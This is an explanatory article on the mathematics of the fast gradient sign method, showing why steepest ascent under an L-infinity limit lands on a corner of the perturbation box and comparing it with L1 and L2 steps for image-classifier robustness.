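# Steepest ascent under an L-infinity limit, and why it picks corners of the perturbation box

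## What problem does someone looking for an adversarial example have to solve?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are pictures. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial, show a photograph that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a faint pattern of noise, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. An attacker works out the noise from the network itself rather than choosing it at random.

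Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced a year later, produces them with very little computation by moving every pixel value up or down by the same fixed amount. When that amount is the most any pixel value may change, the step raises a linear approximation of the model's error as much as possible and ends at a corner of the box of allowed changes.

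### The classifier, the loss and the perturbation

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), with one entry for each pixel in each colour, and outputs a probability for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. The scores depend on x and on the network's weights, θ, which are learned during training.

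The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the correct label is y. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives y. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. Both need the slopes of the loss with respect to what they adjust. The slope for one entry of x is a partial derivative, the rate at which the loss grows as that entry increases and the others stay fixed. The d slopes together form the input gradient, g. Backpropagation, which computes the slopes for the weights during training, also computes g, using one forward and one backward pass through the network.

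The change that the attacker adds to x is the perturbation, δ, with one entry for each entry of x. Its L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among those entries. If the attacker may not move any entry by more than ε, the problem is:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker wants the model to give a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy for this. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. A loss above 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) means that the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more and the label is wrong. Between these two values, the label can be right or wrong.

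Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that makes the network give a particular wrong label. An attack is targeted if it must produce one chosen label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the worst loss within a fixed limit and the distance to the nearest adversarial example as two common measures of the same weakness.

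The fixed-limit version also fits inside training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a problem with two layers:

minimize over θ the average, over pictures and labels (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization looks for weights that make the worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss is small enough for a given picture, no allowed perturbation of that picture can fool the network. Adversarial training follows this approach by training the network on perturbed inputs, which are generated anew against its current weights. Each update uses the slope of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed picture. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the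 loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, and they rely on experiments to support the method instead.

The loss at any δ an attacker finds is only a lower bound on the inner maximum. A poor search therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, and adversarial training with a poor search trains the network on perturbations weaker than the worst case.

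### The perturbation box

Suppose a picture has two entries, x = (0.5, 0.3), and ε is 0.1. The first entry can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4, so the allowed pictures fill a square centred on x. At each of its four corners, both entries have moved by the full 0.1, up or down. With three entries the square becomes a cube with eight corners, and each further entry doubles the number of corners.

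CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is the usual test dataset. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so it has d = 3,072 entries. Image files generally store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Carlini and Wagner follow the common practice of rescaling these numbers to between 0 and 1. The usual ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the original scale. Mądry and colleagues trained with this limit in 2017, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) still uses it for attacks on models that read both pictures and text. The perturbation box for one picture has 2^3072 corners, a number with 925 digits.

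The L-infinity limit applies to each entry separately and doesn't restrict how many entries change. In a box with this many dimensions, pictures within the same ε can therefore be at very different Euclidean distances from the original. Moving a single entry to its limit puts the picture at a distance of 0.031, while moving all 3,072 entries to their limits puts it √3072 times as far away, at about 1.74.

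x + δ must also be a valid picture, so each of its entries has to stay between 0 and 1. This trims the box, because an entry that is already 0 can only go up, and an entry of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. In general, δᵢ runs from the larger of −ε and −xᵢ to the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ. The result is still a box with the same number of corners, though x may no longer be at its centre.

The choice of ε depends on the data. For MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3. They also point out that the exercise stops making sense if an attacker may change every pixel by more than 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

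### Why the L-infinity limit, and how well it matches what people notice

The original argument for this limit came from the precision of digital images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that an 8-bit image discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should keep its answer when every entry changes by less than that. This argument supports an ε of that size, but 8/255 is eight times as large and needs a different justification. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for MNIST, and could justify it because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

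Convention seems to explain much of the remaining preference for the L-infinity norm. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations with the L-infinity norm or a related norm. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had. Another fifth assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

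Sen and colleagues then tested whether people judge changes to a picture by the L-infinity norm. Participants increased a perturbation one step at a time until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. If people judged by the norm, the size of the altered area would make no difference. But on a photograph of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 steps out of 255, and a change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels at 12 steps.

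One of their patterns moves every entry of the picture by the same amount, which makes it a corner of a perturbation box. For a photograph of a macaw, their reported Euclidean distance corresponds to a median threshold of about 8.5 steps, very close to the customary ε. People might still not notice a typical attack at 8/255, because the participants watched the change grow out of the original, and because this pattern brightens dark entries and darkens bright ones, which reduces the contrast of the whole picture. An attack's noise need not do that.

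Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that a small L-infinity distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike to a person. Slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves it looking much the same, yet in their examples this changed some entry by at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. They also asked 99 people to label CIFAR-10 pictures. Average accuracy was 91% on unaltered pictures, 79% on adversarial pictures at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 that the researchers had adjusted to stay similar to the originals, and 36% on pictures at the same distance that they had adjusted to look dissimilar. An ε of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that pictures altered within a lower limit might not fool people at all.

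Recent papers use the word "imperceptible" more carefully. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* describes its perturbations at 8/255 as small but does not claim that they are invisible. Neither does *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its images' average score on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, falls from 0.85 at 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255. How visible the changes are depends on the attack method as well as the limit. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each picked the 20 most altered of 40 pictures, all from attacks with an ε of 16. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

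Carlini and colleagues accept that limits of this kind are a highly restricted model of real threats, but defend them for two reasons. A precise set of allowed changes lets others test and refute a claim of robustness, and a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The second reason is weaker for an attacker who cannot set pixel values directly and must, for example, put a sticker on a road sign. The box is better as a well-defined test of the worst case than as a description of human sight.

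### Why attackers replace the loss with a linear approximation

The loss of a neural network over the box usually has more than one peak, so an attacker who keeps moving uphill may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Most image networks contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. As x moves, units switch on and off, and the slopes of the loss change at each switch. Mądry and colleagues found many widely separated local maxima in the boxes around MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker cannot tell from the slopes at one peak whether a higher peak exists elsewhere.

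Checking every possibility is infeasible. Even if each entry could take only the 17 whole-number values within eight steps of its original, a CIFAR-10 picture would have 17^3072 versions to check, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure. A few hundred samples can estimate an average well, but the inner maximization requires finding the single worst point.

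Attackers therefore simplify the problem with the tangent-line idea from first-year calculus. Close to x, the loss is approximately its value at x plus the slope in each coordinate times the distance moved in that coordinate:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

If a picture has two entries and g = (2, −1), the perturbation δ = (0.01, 0.02) changes the approximate loss by 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. An attacker with ε = 0.02 could therefore change one coordinate by the full amount allowed without increasing the approximate loss. Since L(θ, x, y) does not depend on δ, the simplified problem is to make g·δ as large as possible inside the box, which requires only g from the network.

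Goodfellow and colleagues thought the approximation reasonable for real networks, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear from input to logits within each of many small regions. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that pictures and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, with significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The network is therefore not exactly linear across the whole step, though the approximation may still be good if the slopes change little from one region to the next. Calculus guarantees accuracy only as δ shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy at a fixed distance such as 8/255.

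### White-box and black-box access

To compute g, the attacker needs the network's weights. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to submit pictures and read the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box access is the most common assumption in robustness research, because it enables the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

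Hiding the weights still makes the attacker's job harder. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures. They attacked it with seven steps of projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the sign step. Perturbations computed from the network's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while those computed on an independently trained copy reduced it less, to 64.2%. One reason Carlini and Wagner give for assuming white-box access is that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, compute g on it, and try the result on the original.

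## Why does the best step lie at a corner of the box?

Under the linear approximation of the loss, the attacker has to maximize g·δ while keeping every entry δᵢ between −ε and ε. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the solution, δ = ε·sign(g), without a proof. Here sign(g) replaces each positive entry of g with +1 and each negative entry with −1. The proof is short and uses only the fact that the box limits each coordinate separately.

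### One coordinate at a time

The sum g·δ has one term, gᵢδᵢ, for each coordinate, and each δᵢ appears in only one term. Each δᵢ can also take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are. The attacker can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately.

For a single coordinate, the graph of gᵢδᵢ against δᵢ is a straight line with slope gᵢ. If gᵢ is positive, the line rises from left to right and is highest at δᵢ = ε, where the term equals εgᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, the line falls and is highest at δᵢ = −ε, where the term equals −εgᵢ, a positive number. In both cases the largest value is ε|gᵢ|, and stopping anywhere short of the limit gives less. Adding the coordinates together gives:

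largest value of g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the L1 norm of g. The best δ is a corner of the box because each of its entries is at one of its two limits.

If the gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises with the first and third entries of the input and falls with the second, so the best perturbation is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The three terms of g·δ are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, for a total gain of 0.45. This equals ε times the L1 norm of g, which is 4.5.

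The sizes of the slopes affect the gain but not the choice of corner. If g were (0.01, −40, 2), the best perturbation would be the same. The third entry should move as far as the first, even though its slope is only a sixth as large, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the first can move. An attacker who instead moved each entry in proportion to its slope, with the largest move set to 0.1, would choose roughly (0.1, −0.033, 0.017) and gain only 0.34.

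*Learning Sign-Constrained Support Vector Machines* (2021) applies the same argument outside adversarial attacks, to one step in training a type of linear classifier. Each variable in that step lies between 0 and 1, and the problem splits into n separate ones. The solution is 1 wherever the slope is positive and 0 elsewhere, which is again a corner of the box. The argument therefore also works for a box that isn't centred on zero.

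### How large the gain is

The gain of ε‖g‖₁ is the largest that any perturbation in the box can produce in the linear approximation. If the model's output is a linear function of the picture, with weights w, the formula is exact. Lecture notes from MIT use this case to show that a perturbation within the limit can raise the output by ε‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues show how the gain depends on dimension. If a linear model has n weights with an average absolute value of m, the step raises the output by εmn. Under the linear approximation, the same formula holds for a network, with the input gradient in place of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255, the gain is about 96 times the average absolute slope, because 3,072 small contributions all have the same sign. Doubling the number of entries at the same average slope would double the gain without moving any entry further.

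Most corners are far worse than the best one. If an attacker chose +ε or −ε for each entry by tossing a coin, the contributions would tend to cancel. The gain would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε times the Euclidean length of g. If all 3,072 slopes had the same absolute value, the best corner would gain √3072, or about 55, times that standard deviation. The attacker therefore needs the signs of g to find the best corner.

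A wrong sign lowers the total by 2ε|gᵢ|, because that entry then subtracts ε|gᵢ| instead of adding it. In the three-entry example, a mistake in the third sign lowers the total from 0.45 to 0.35, and a mistake in the first lowers it to −0.15. Getting every sign wrong gives the opposite corner, where the linear approximation is lowest.

### The proof by linear programming

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The attacker's problem is a linear program with two inequalities for each coordinate. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the fast gradient sign method as a linear program and then use a standard theorem that a linear function on a polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides) reaches its maximum at an extreme point, or corner.

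An extreme point of a shape is one that does not lie between two other points of the shape. The extreme points of the perturbation box are exactly its corners. If some entry of δ is strictly inside its limits, moving it slightly up and slightly down by the same amount gives two other points of the box, with δ halfway between them. A corner cannot lie between two other points of the box, because each of its entries can move in only one direction.

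The theorem holds because every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. For the box, coin tosses give suitable weights. If ε = 0.1 and δ₁ = 0.05, for example, a coin that gives +0.1 with probability 3/4 and −0.1 otherwise has an average of 0.05. Tossing a separate coin for each coordinate, biased to match that entry of δ, produces a random corner whose average position is δ. Because g·δ is linear in δ, its value at δ is the average of its values at these corners. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so some corner does at least as well as δ.

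The three-entry example has only eight corners, which makes it possible to check them all:

| Corner δ | g·δ |
|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.35 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.15 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | −0.15 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | −0.25 |
| (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.35 |
| (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.45 |

The original picture, at δ = 0, is the equally weighted average of all eight corners, so the gains in the table add up to zero.

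For the box alone, the linear-programming proof gives less information than the coordinate proof. It shows that some corner is best but not which one, and a CIFAR-10 box has 2^3072 corners, too many to compare. The coordinate proof identifies the best corner from the signs of the gradient's 3,072 entries and also gives the size of the gain.

Linear programming becomes more useful when the limits tie the coordinates together. Suppose the attacker must also leave the total brightness of the picture unchanged, so that the entries of δ add up to zero. The coordinate proof no longer applies, because raising one entry now requires lowering another. The linear programming theorem still applies, because the allowed perturbations form a polytope, here a flat hexagon cut through the middle of the cube. For g = (3, −1, 0.5), the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0), with a gain of 0.40. (When the entries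 add up to zero, g·δ equals 2.5δ₁ − 1.5δ₂, which cannot exceed 0.40.) This is a corner of the hexagon but not of the cube, because its third entry is 0 rather than ±0.1. The theorem puts every coordinate at one of its own limits only when the polytope is a box.

The theorem also holds for any g, so it is useful even to an attacker who cannot compute g. Moon and colleagues use it to motivate a black-box attack that considers only the corners. The attack chooses +ε or −ε for each pixel and queries the model to see which choices raise the loss. Because a real network's loss is not linear, the theorem does not guarantee that the best perturbation lies at a corner. The weighted-average argument also works for convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, but a network's loss need not be convex.

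### When some slopes are zero

If gᵢ = 0, the term gᵢδᵢ is zero whatever δᵢ is, so every choice within the limits is equally good. With g = (3, 0, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbations are those of the form (0.1, δ₂, 0.1), and each gains 0.35. They fill an edge of the cube, including its two corners. If two slopes are zero, the best perturbations fill a square face, and if all three are zero, they fill the whole cube. In general, k zero slopes leave 2^k corners tied for best, along with every point between them.

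At least one best perturbation is therefore a corner. If no slope is zero, that corner is the only best perturbation.

When a slope is zero, the result of ε·sign(g) depends on how sign(0) is defined. NumPy and PyTorch define it as 0, so for g = (3, 0, 0.5) they give δ = (0.1, 0, 0.1), the midpoint of the edge, which is a best perturbation but not a corner. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) uses the same convention. It derives the sign step as a limiting case of a formula for other norms, assuming that every slope is nonzero.

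Other papers define the step so that it always lands on a corner. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011), which solves the same linear problem as part of a general optimization method, restricts the sign function to the values −1 and 1. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) analyzes a linear classifier coordinate by coordinate and groups zero weights with the positive ones. All these choices give the same g·δ, but they can give different values of the real loss, because an entry whose slope is zero at the original picture may still affect the loss further away.

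Ties can also cause problems in adversarial training. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) shows this with a problem that has a single weight θ. The loss is θδ, where δ can be anything from −1 to 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to θ, so a training step would lower θ. But moving θ away from zero in either direction raises the worst-case loss.

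Mądry and colleagues claimed that a nonzero slope at any one worst-case perturbation gives a direction in which training can reduce the worst-case loss. The example refutes this. Danskin's theorem guarantees such a direction given smoothness, an exact solution of the inner problem, and only one worst-case perturbation. Cevher adds that the failure does not seem to matter in practice.

### How rounding can make every slope zero

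Networks and computers systematically produce slopes of exactly zero, which would be rare if slopes took arbitrary values. For example, a ReLU has a slope of zero when its input is negative. If a pixel connects to the output only through such inactive units, its entry in g is exactly zero.

Rounding can set every component of g to zero, as Carlini and Wagner found when they studied defensive distillation. This proposed defence trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, called the temperature, and then uses the network without the division. The network learns much larger logits to compensate. With a temperature of 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

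When the logit gaps are this large, softmax gives the predicted class a probability close to 1. Every other class's probability shrinks exponentially as its logit falls further below the largest one, and at a gap of roughly 100 it becomes too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The computer then stores exactly 1 for the predicted class and exactly 0 for the others.

If the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, every slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is zero, because the slope for the correct class is its probability minus 1 and the slope for any other class is that class's probability. Backpropagation multiplies these zeros by the slopes of the earlier layers, so every entry of the gradient g is also zero. With sign(0) = 0, the attack returns the original picture.

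Because the computed gradient is zero, every perturbation in the box is an equally good solution to the linear problem, including one that leaves the original picture unchanged. The true slopes are tiny but not zero. The best corner depends only on their signs, so in exact arithmetic it would stay the same if all the slopes were multiplied by the same tiny positive number, but rounding them to zero erases the signs.

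Dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax prevents the rounding, but Carlini and Wagner report that the distilled network still resisted the fast gradient sign method after this change, and they could not explain why. Vanishing gradients therefore explain only part of the method's failure. Their own L-infinity attack, which works with the logits directly, found an adversarial example for every picture they tried. On CIFAR-10, with the target class chosen at random, the average L-infinity distance was 0.023, which is less than 8/255.

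### Keeping pixel values valid

The sign step can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy, described in course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, is to clip the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In the lecture slides *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, Chan (2020) states without proof that the clipped step exactly solves the linear problem when the pixel range is added as a constraint, even though the valid perturbations then form a smaller box.

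The best step still lies at a corner of the trimmed box. The box's limits apply to each coordinate separately, so the best choice is the upper limit where gᵢ is positive and the lower limit where gᵢ is negative.

Clipping the sign step gives the same values. If gᵢ is positive, the sign step moves the entry to xᵢ + ε, and clipping lowers this to 1 if it exceeds 1. The change is then the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ, which is its upper limit. If gᵢ is negative, the sign step moves the entry to xᵢ − ε, and clipping raises this to 0 if it is below 0. The change is then the larger of −ε and −xᵢ, which is its lower limit. Clipping therefore gives a best perturbation in the trimmed box, and that perturbation is a corner when no slope is zero.

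For x = (0.95, 0.5, 0.02), with the same g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the sign step gives (1.05, 0.4, 0.12), which clipping changes to (1, 0.4, 0.12). The perturbation is then (0.05, −0.1, 0.1), and the gain is 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.30. The entire drop from 0.45 comes from the first entry, which has the steepest slope but can rise by only 0.05 instead of 0.1. The third entry is close to 0, but clipping doesn't affect it because it moves up. If its slope had been −0.5, it could have moved down by only 0.02 and would have added 0.01 to the gain.

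A corner of the trimmed box can leave some entries unchanged. A completely black pixel is already at its lower limit of 0, so if its slope is negative, the best step leaves it there. This is common in MNIST, where most of each picture is black background. On such a picture, the best perturbation may leave many pixels unchanged, and its gain may be well below ε‖g‖₁.

Under an L-infinity limit, clipping the best unrestricted step gives the best valid step, because each entry has its own limit and can't use movement that another loses. This is not generally true under a limit on Euclidean distance, where stopping one entry early leaves some distance that the others could use.

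## What does steepest ascent mean, and what would other norms choose?

Calculus courses teach that the steepest way uphill is along the gradient. For g = (3, −1, 0.5), this direction moves the first entry six times as far as the third, whereas the sign step moves them equally far. Both directions can be steepest, because "steepest" depends on how one measures the size of a step.

Under the linear approximation, doubling δ doubles the gain g·δ, so no step is best until the attacker limits its size. The steepest ascent step of size ε is the δ that makes g·δ largest among all steps with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖·‖ can be any norm, meaning any measure of size that is positive for every nonzero vector, grows in proportion when the vector is scaled up, and never gives a sum of vectors a size greater than the sum of their sizes. Unless g is zero, the best step has size exactly ε, because lengthening a shorter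 uphill step would increase the gain. The norm therefore determines the step's direction, and ε determines its size.

Textbooks usually cover minimizing a function, so they use the term "steepest descent." *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) also uses that term for an attacker's steps, even though they raise the loss.

### Why the gradient is steepest only for Euclidean distance

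The Euclidean or L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If θ is the angle between g and δ, then g·δ = ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ. For a fixed length, this product is largest when θ is zero, so the best step of length ε is εg/‖g‖₂, and its gain is ε‖g‖₂. In the example, with ε = 0.1, the step is about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) and the gain is about 0.320.

The Euclidean norm and its multiples are the only norms for which the best step points along g for every g. The steps of size at most 1 form the norm's unit ball. Steps with equal gain lie on a plane at right angles to g, and the best step is where the farthest such plane touches the ball. If the best step always points along g, the touching plane at every point of the surface is at right angles to the line from the centre. Moving along the surface then never changes the distance from the centre, so the ball must be round.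 Under other norms, the best step can still point along g for some gradients, as the sign step does for g = (2, −2, 2).

Even the Euclidean answer depends on the units of each coordinate. *Unconstrained minimization*, slides for a 2009 MIT course, gives the steepest step for norms whose ball is an ellipsoid. Suppose movement in the third entry counts only a sixth as much as movement in the others. For g = (3, −1, 0.5), the best step of size 0.1 under this norm is about (0.069, −0.023, 0.413), so the entry with the smallest slope moves farthest. We get the same step if we measure the third entry in units six times as large and follow the ordinary gradient.

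### The dual norm and Hölder's inequality

The gain from the steepest step of size 1 is the dual norm of g:

‖g‖\* = largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The best step of size ε gains ε‖g‖\*, where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient. For the L-infinity norm, the coordinate-by-coordinate proof showed that the dual norm is ‖g‖₁, which is 4.5 in the example. The Euclidean norm is its own dual and gives 3.20. The dual of the L1 norm is the largest absolute slope, which is 3 here.

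All three belong to the family of Lp norms, where p is at least 1:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limit is the L-infinity norm. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality provides the upper bound on the gain:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ

For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the proof starts from Young's inequality, ab ≤ aᵖ/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b. Suppose ‖δ‖ₚ and ‖g‖_q both equal 1. Setting a = |δᵢ| and b = |gᵢ| and adding over all coordinates shows that the sum of |δᵢ||gᵢ| is at most 1/p + 1/q, which is 1. Rescaling the two vectors gives the general inequality. When p = 1, each coordinate contributes at most |δᵢ| times the largest |gⱼ|, so the sum is at most ‖δ‖₁ times that largest value.

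Lyu and colleagues used the dual norm to turn the attack into a training penalty. Under the linear approximation, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖_q, so training against the attack penalizes large gradients. An L-infinity limit gives an L1 penalty, which they considered unnatural because it does not treat all directions alike. They mainly tested the Euclidean version.

### The best step for any p

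Hölder's inequality limits the gain but does not show which step reaches it. To find that step, treat the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ as a budget. Moving entry i slightly further adds to the gain at the rate |gᵢ| and uses up budget at the rate p|δᵢ|ᵖ⁻¹. At the best step the ratio of these two rates must be the same for every entry with a nonzero slope, or the attacker could gain more by shifting budget from one entry to another. So |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Adding the signs and scaling to size ε gives:

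δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

This step gains ε‖g‖_q, which equals Hölder's upper bound, so no other step of the same size can gain more. Lyu and colleagues derived the formula in 2015, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses it for p ≥ 2.

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how much the sizes of the slopes affect the step. At p = 2 it is 1, and the step is the scaled gradient. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0, and since any positive number to the power 0 is 1, the step approaches ε·sign(g) when no slope is zero. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and every entry except the one with the largest absolute slope shrinks to 0. The L1 step therefore moves a single coordinate. In the example, the step is (0.1, 0, 0) and the gain is 0.30. If several slopes tie for largest, any split of the budget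 among them gives the same gain.

Intermediate values of p blend these behaviours. With p = 4, the example gives about (0.093, −0.065, 0.051) and a gain of 0.370. The first entry moves only 1.8 times as far as the third, although its slope is six times as large. With p = 32, the first entry moves 6% further than the third.

Mehouachi and Jabari compare the effect of a large p to a high-pass filter, which suppresses only the slopes close to zero. The suppression is mild. At p = 32, an entry whose slope is a thousandth of the largest still moves 80% as far. But for any finite p above 1, an entry's movement shrinks smoothly to zero as its slope does, whereas under the sign step it jumps from ε to −ε when the slope changes sign.

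### Boxes, spheres and cross-polytopes

The best step under each of the three main norms depends on the shape of that norm's ball. The L2 ball is a solid sphere, and every point on its surface is the best step for some gradient. Any change in the direction of g changes the best step.

The L1 ball is a cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. Its vertices lie on the coordinate axes, two for each entry. As with any polytope, at least one best step is at a vertex. Here, that step moves one coordinate up or down by the full ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cross-polytope has 6,144 vertices, while the L-infinity box has 2^3072 corners. The chosen vertex stays the same until another entry of the gradient g becomes the largest in absolute value. If g changed from (3, −1, 0.5) to (3, −3.1, 0.5), the L1 step would switch from raising the first entry to lowering the second.

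That same change in g would leave the best corner of the box where it was, because no slope changes sign.

### Why the gains do not rank the norms

At size 0.1, the gains in the example are 0.45 for L-infinity, 0.320 for L2 and 0.30 for L1. The same numerical limit allows larger perturbations under L-infinity, so these gains don't show that the L-infinity attack is the strongest. At equal radius, the L1 cross-polytope fits inside the L2 sphere, which fits inside the L-infinity box. The corner (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) of the box, for example, has a Euclidean length of 0.173 and an L1 size of 0.3.

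A fairer comparison scales each direction to fit each budget:

| Direction of the step | Gain at L-infinity size 0.1 | Gain at L2 size 0.1 | Gain at L1 size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(g) | 0.45 | 0.260 | 0.15 |
| g | 0.342 | 0.320 | 0.228 |
| first coordinate only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each direction is the best of the three only under its own norm.

Researchers choose a separate limit for each norm. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual values for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Even with these limits, which step gains most depends on the gradient. If all 3,072 slopes had the same absolute value m, the L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps would gain about 96m, 28m and 12m. If only one slope M were nonzero, they would gain 0.031M, 0.5M and 12M, ignoring the range of valid pixel values.

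Maini and colleagues compare actual losses instead of linear gains. Their attack, multi steepest descent, computes the L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps at every iteration, projects each result back into its own ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. They used it for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively. The resulting network classified 47.0% of images correctly when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for the best simpler way of combining separate attacks.

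### The angle between the sign step and the gradient

If no slope is zero, sign(g) has d entries of ±1 and a Euclidean length of √d. Its product with g is ‖g‖₁, because each slope meets its own sign. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is therefore:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

In the example this is 4.5 / (1.732 × 3.202), or 0.81, an angle of about 36°. The same ratio appears in the L2 column of the table, where the sign direction gains 0.260 out of a possible 0.320 for a given Euclidean length.

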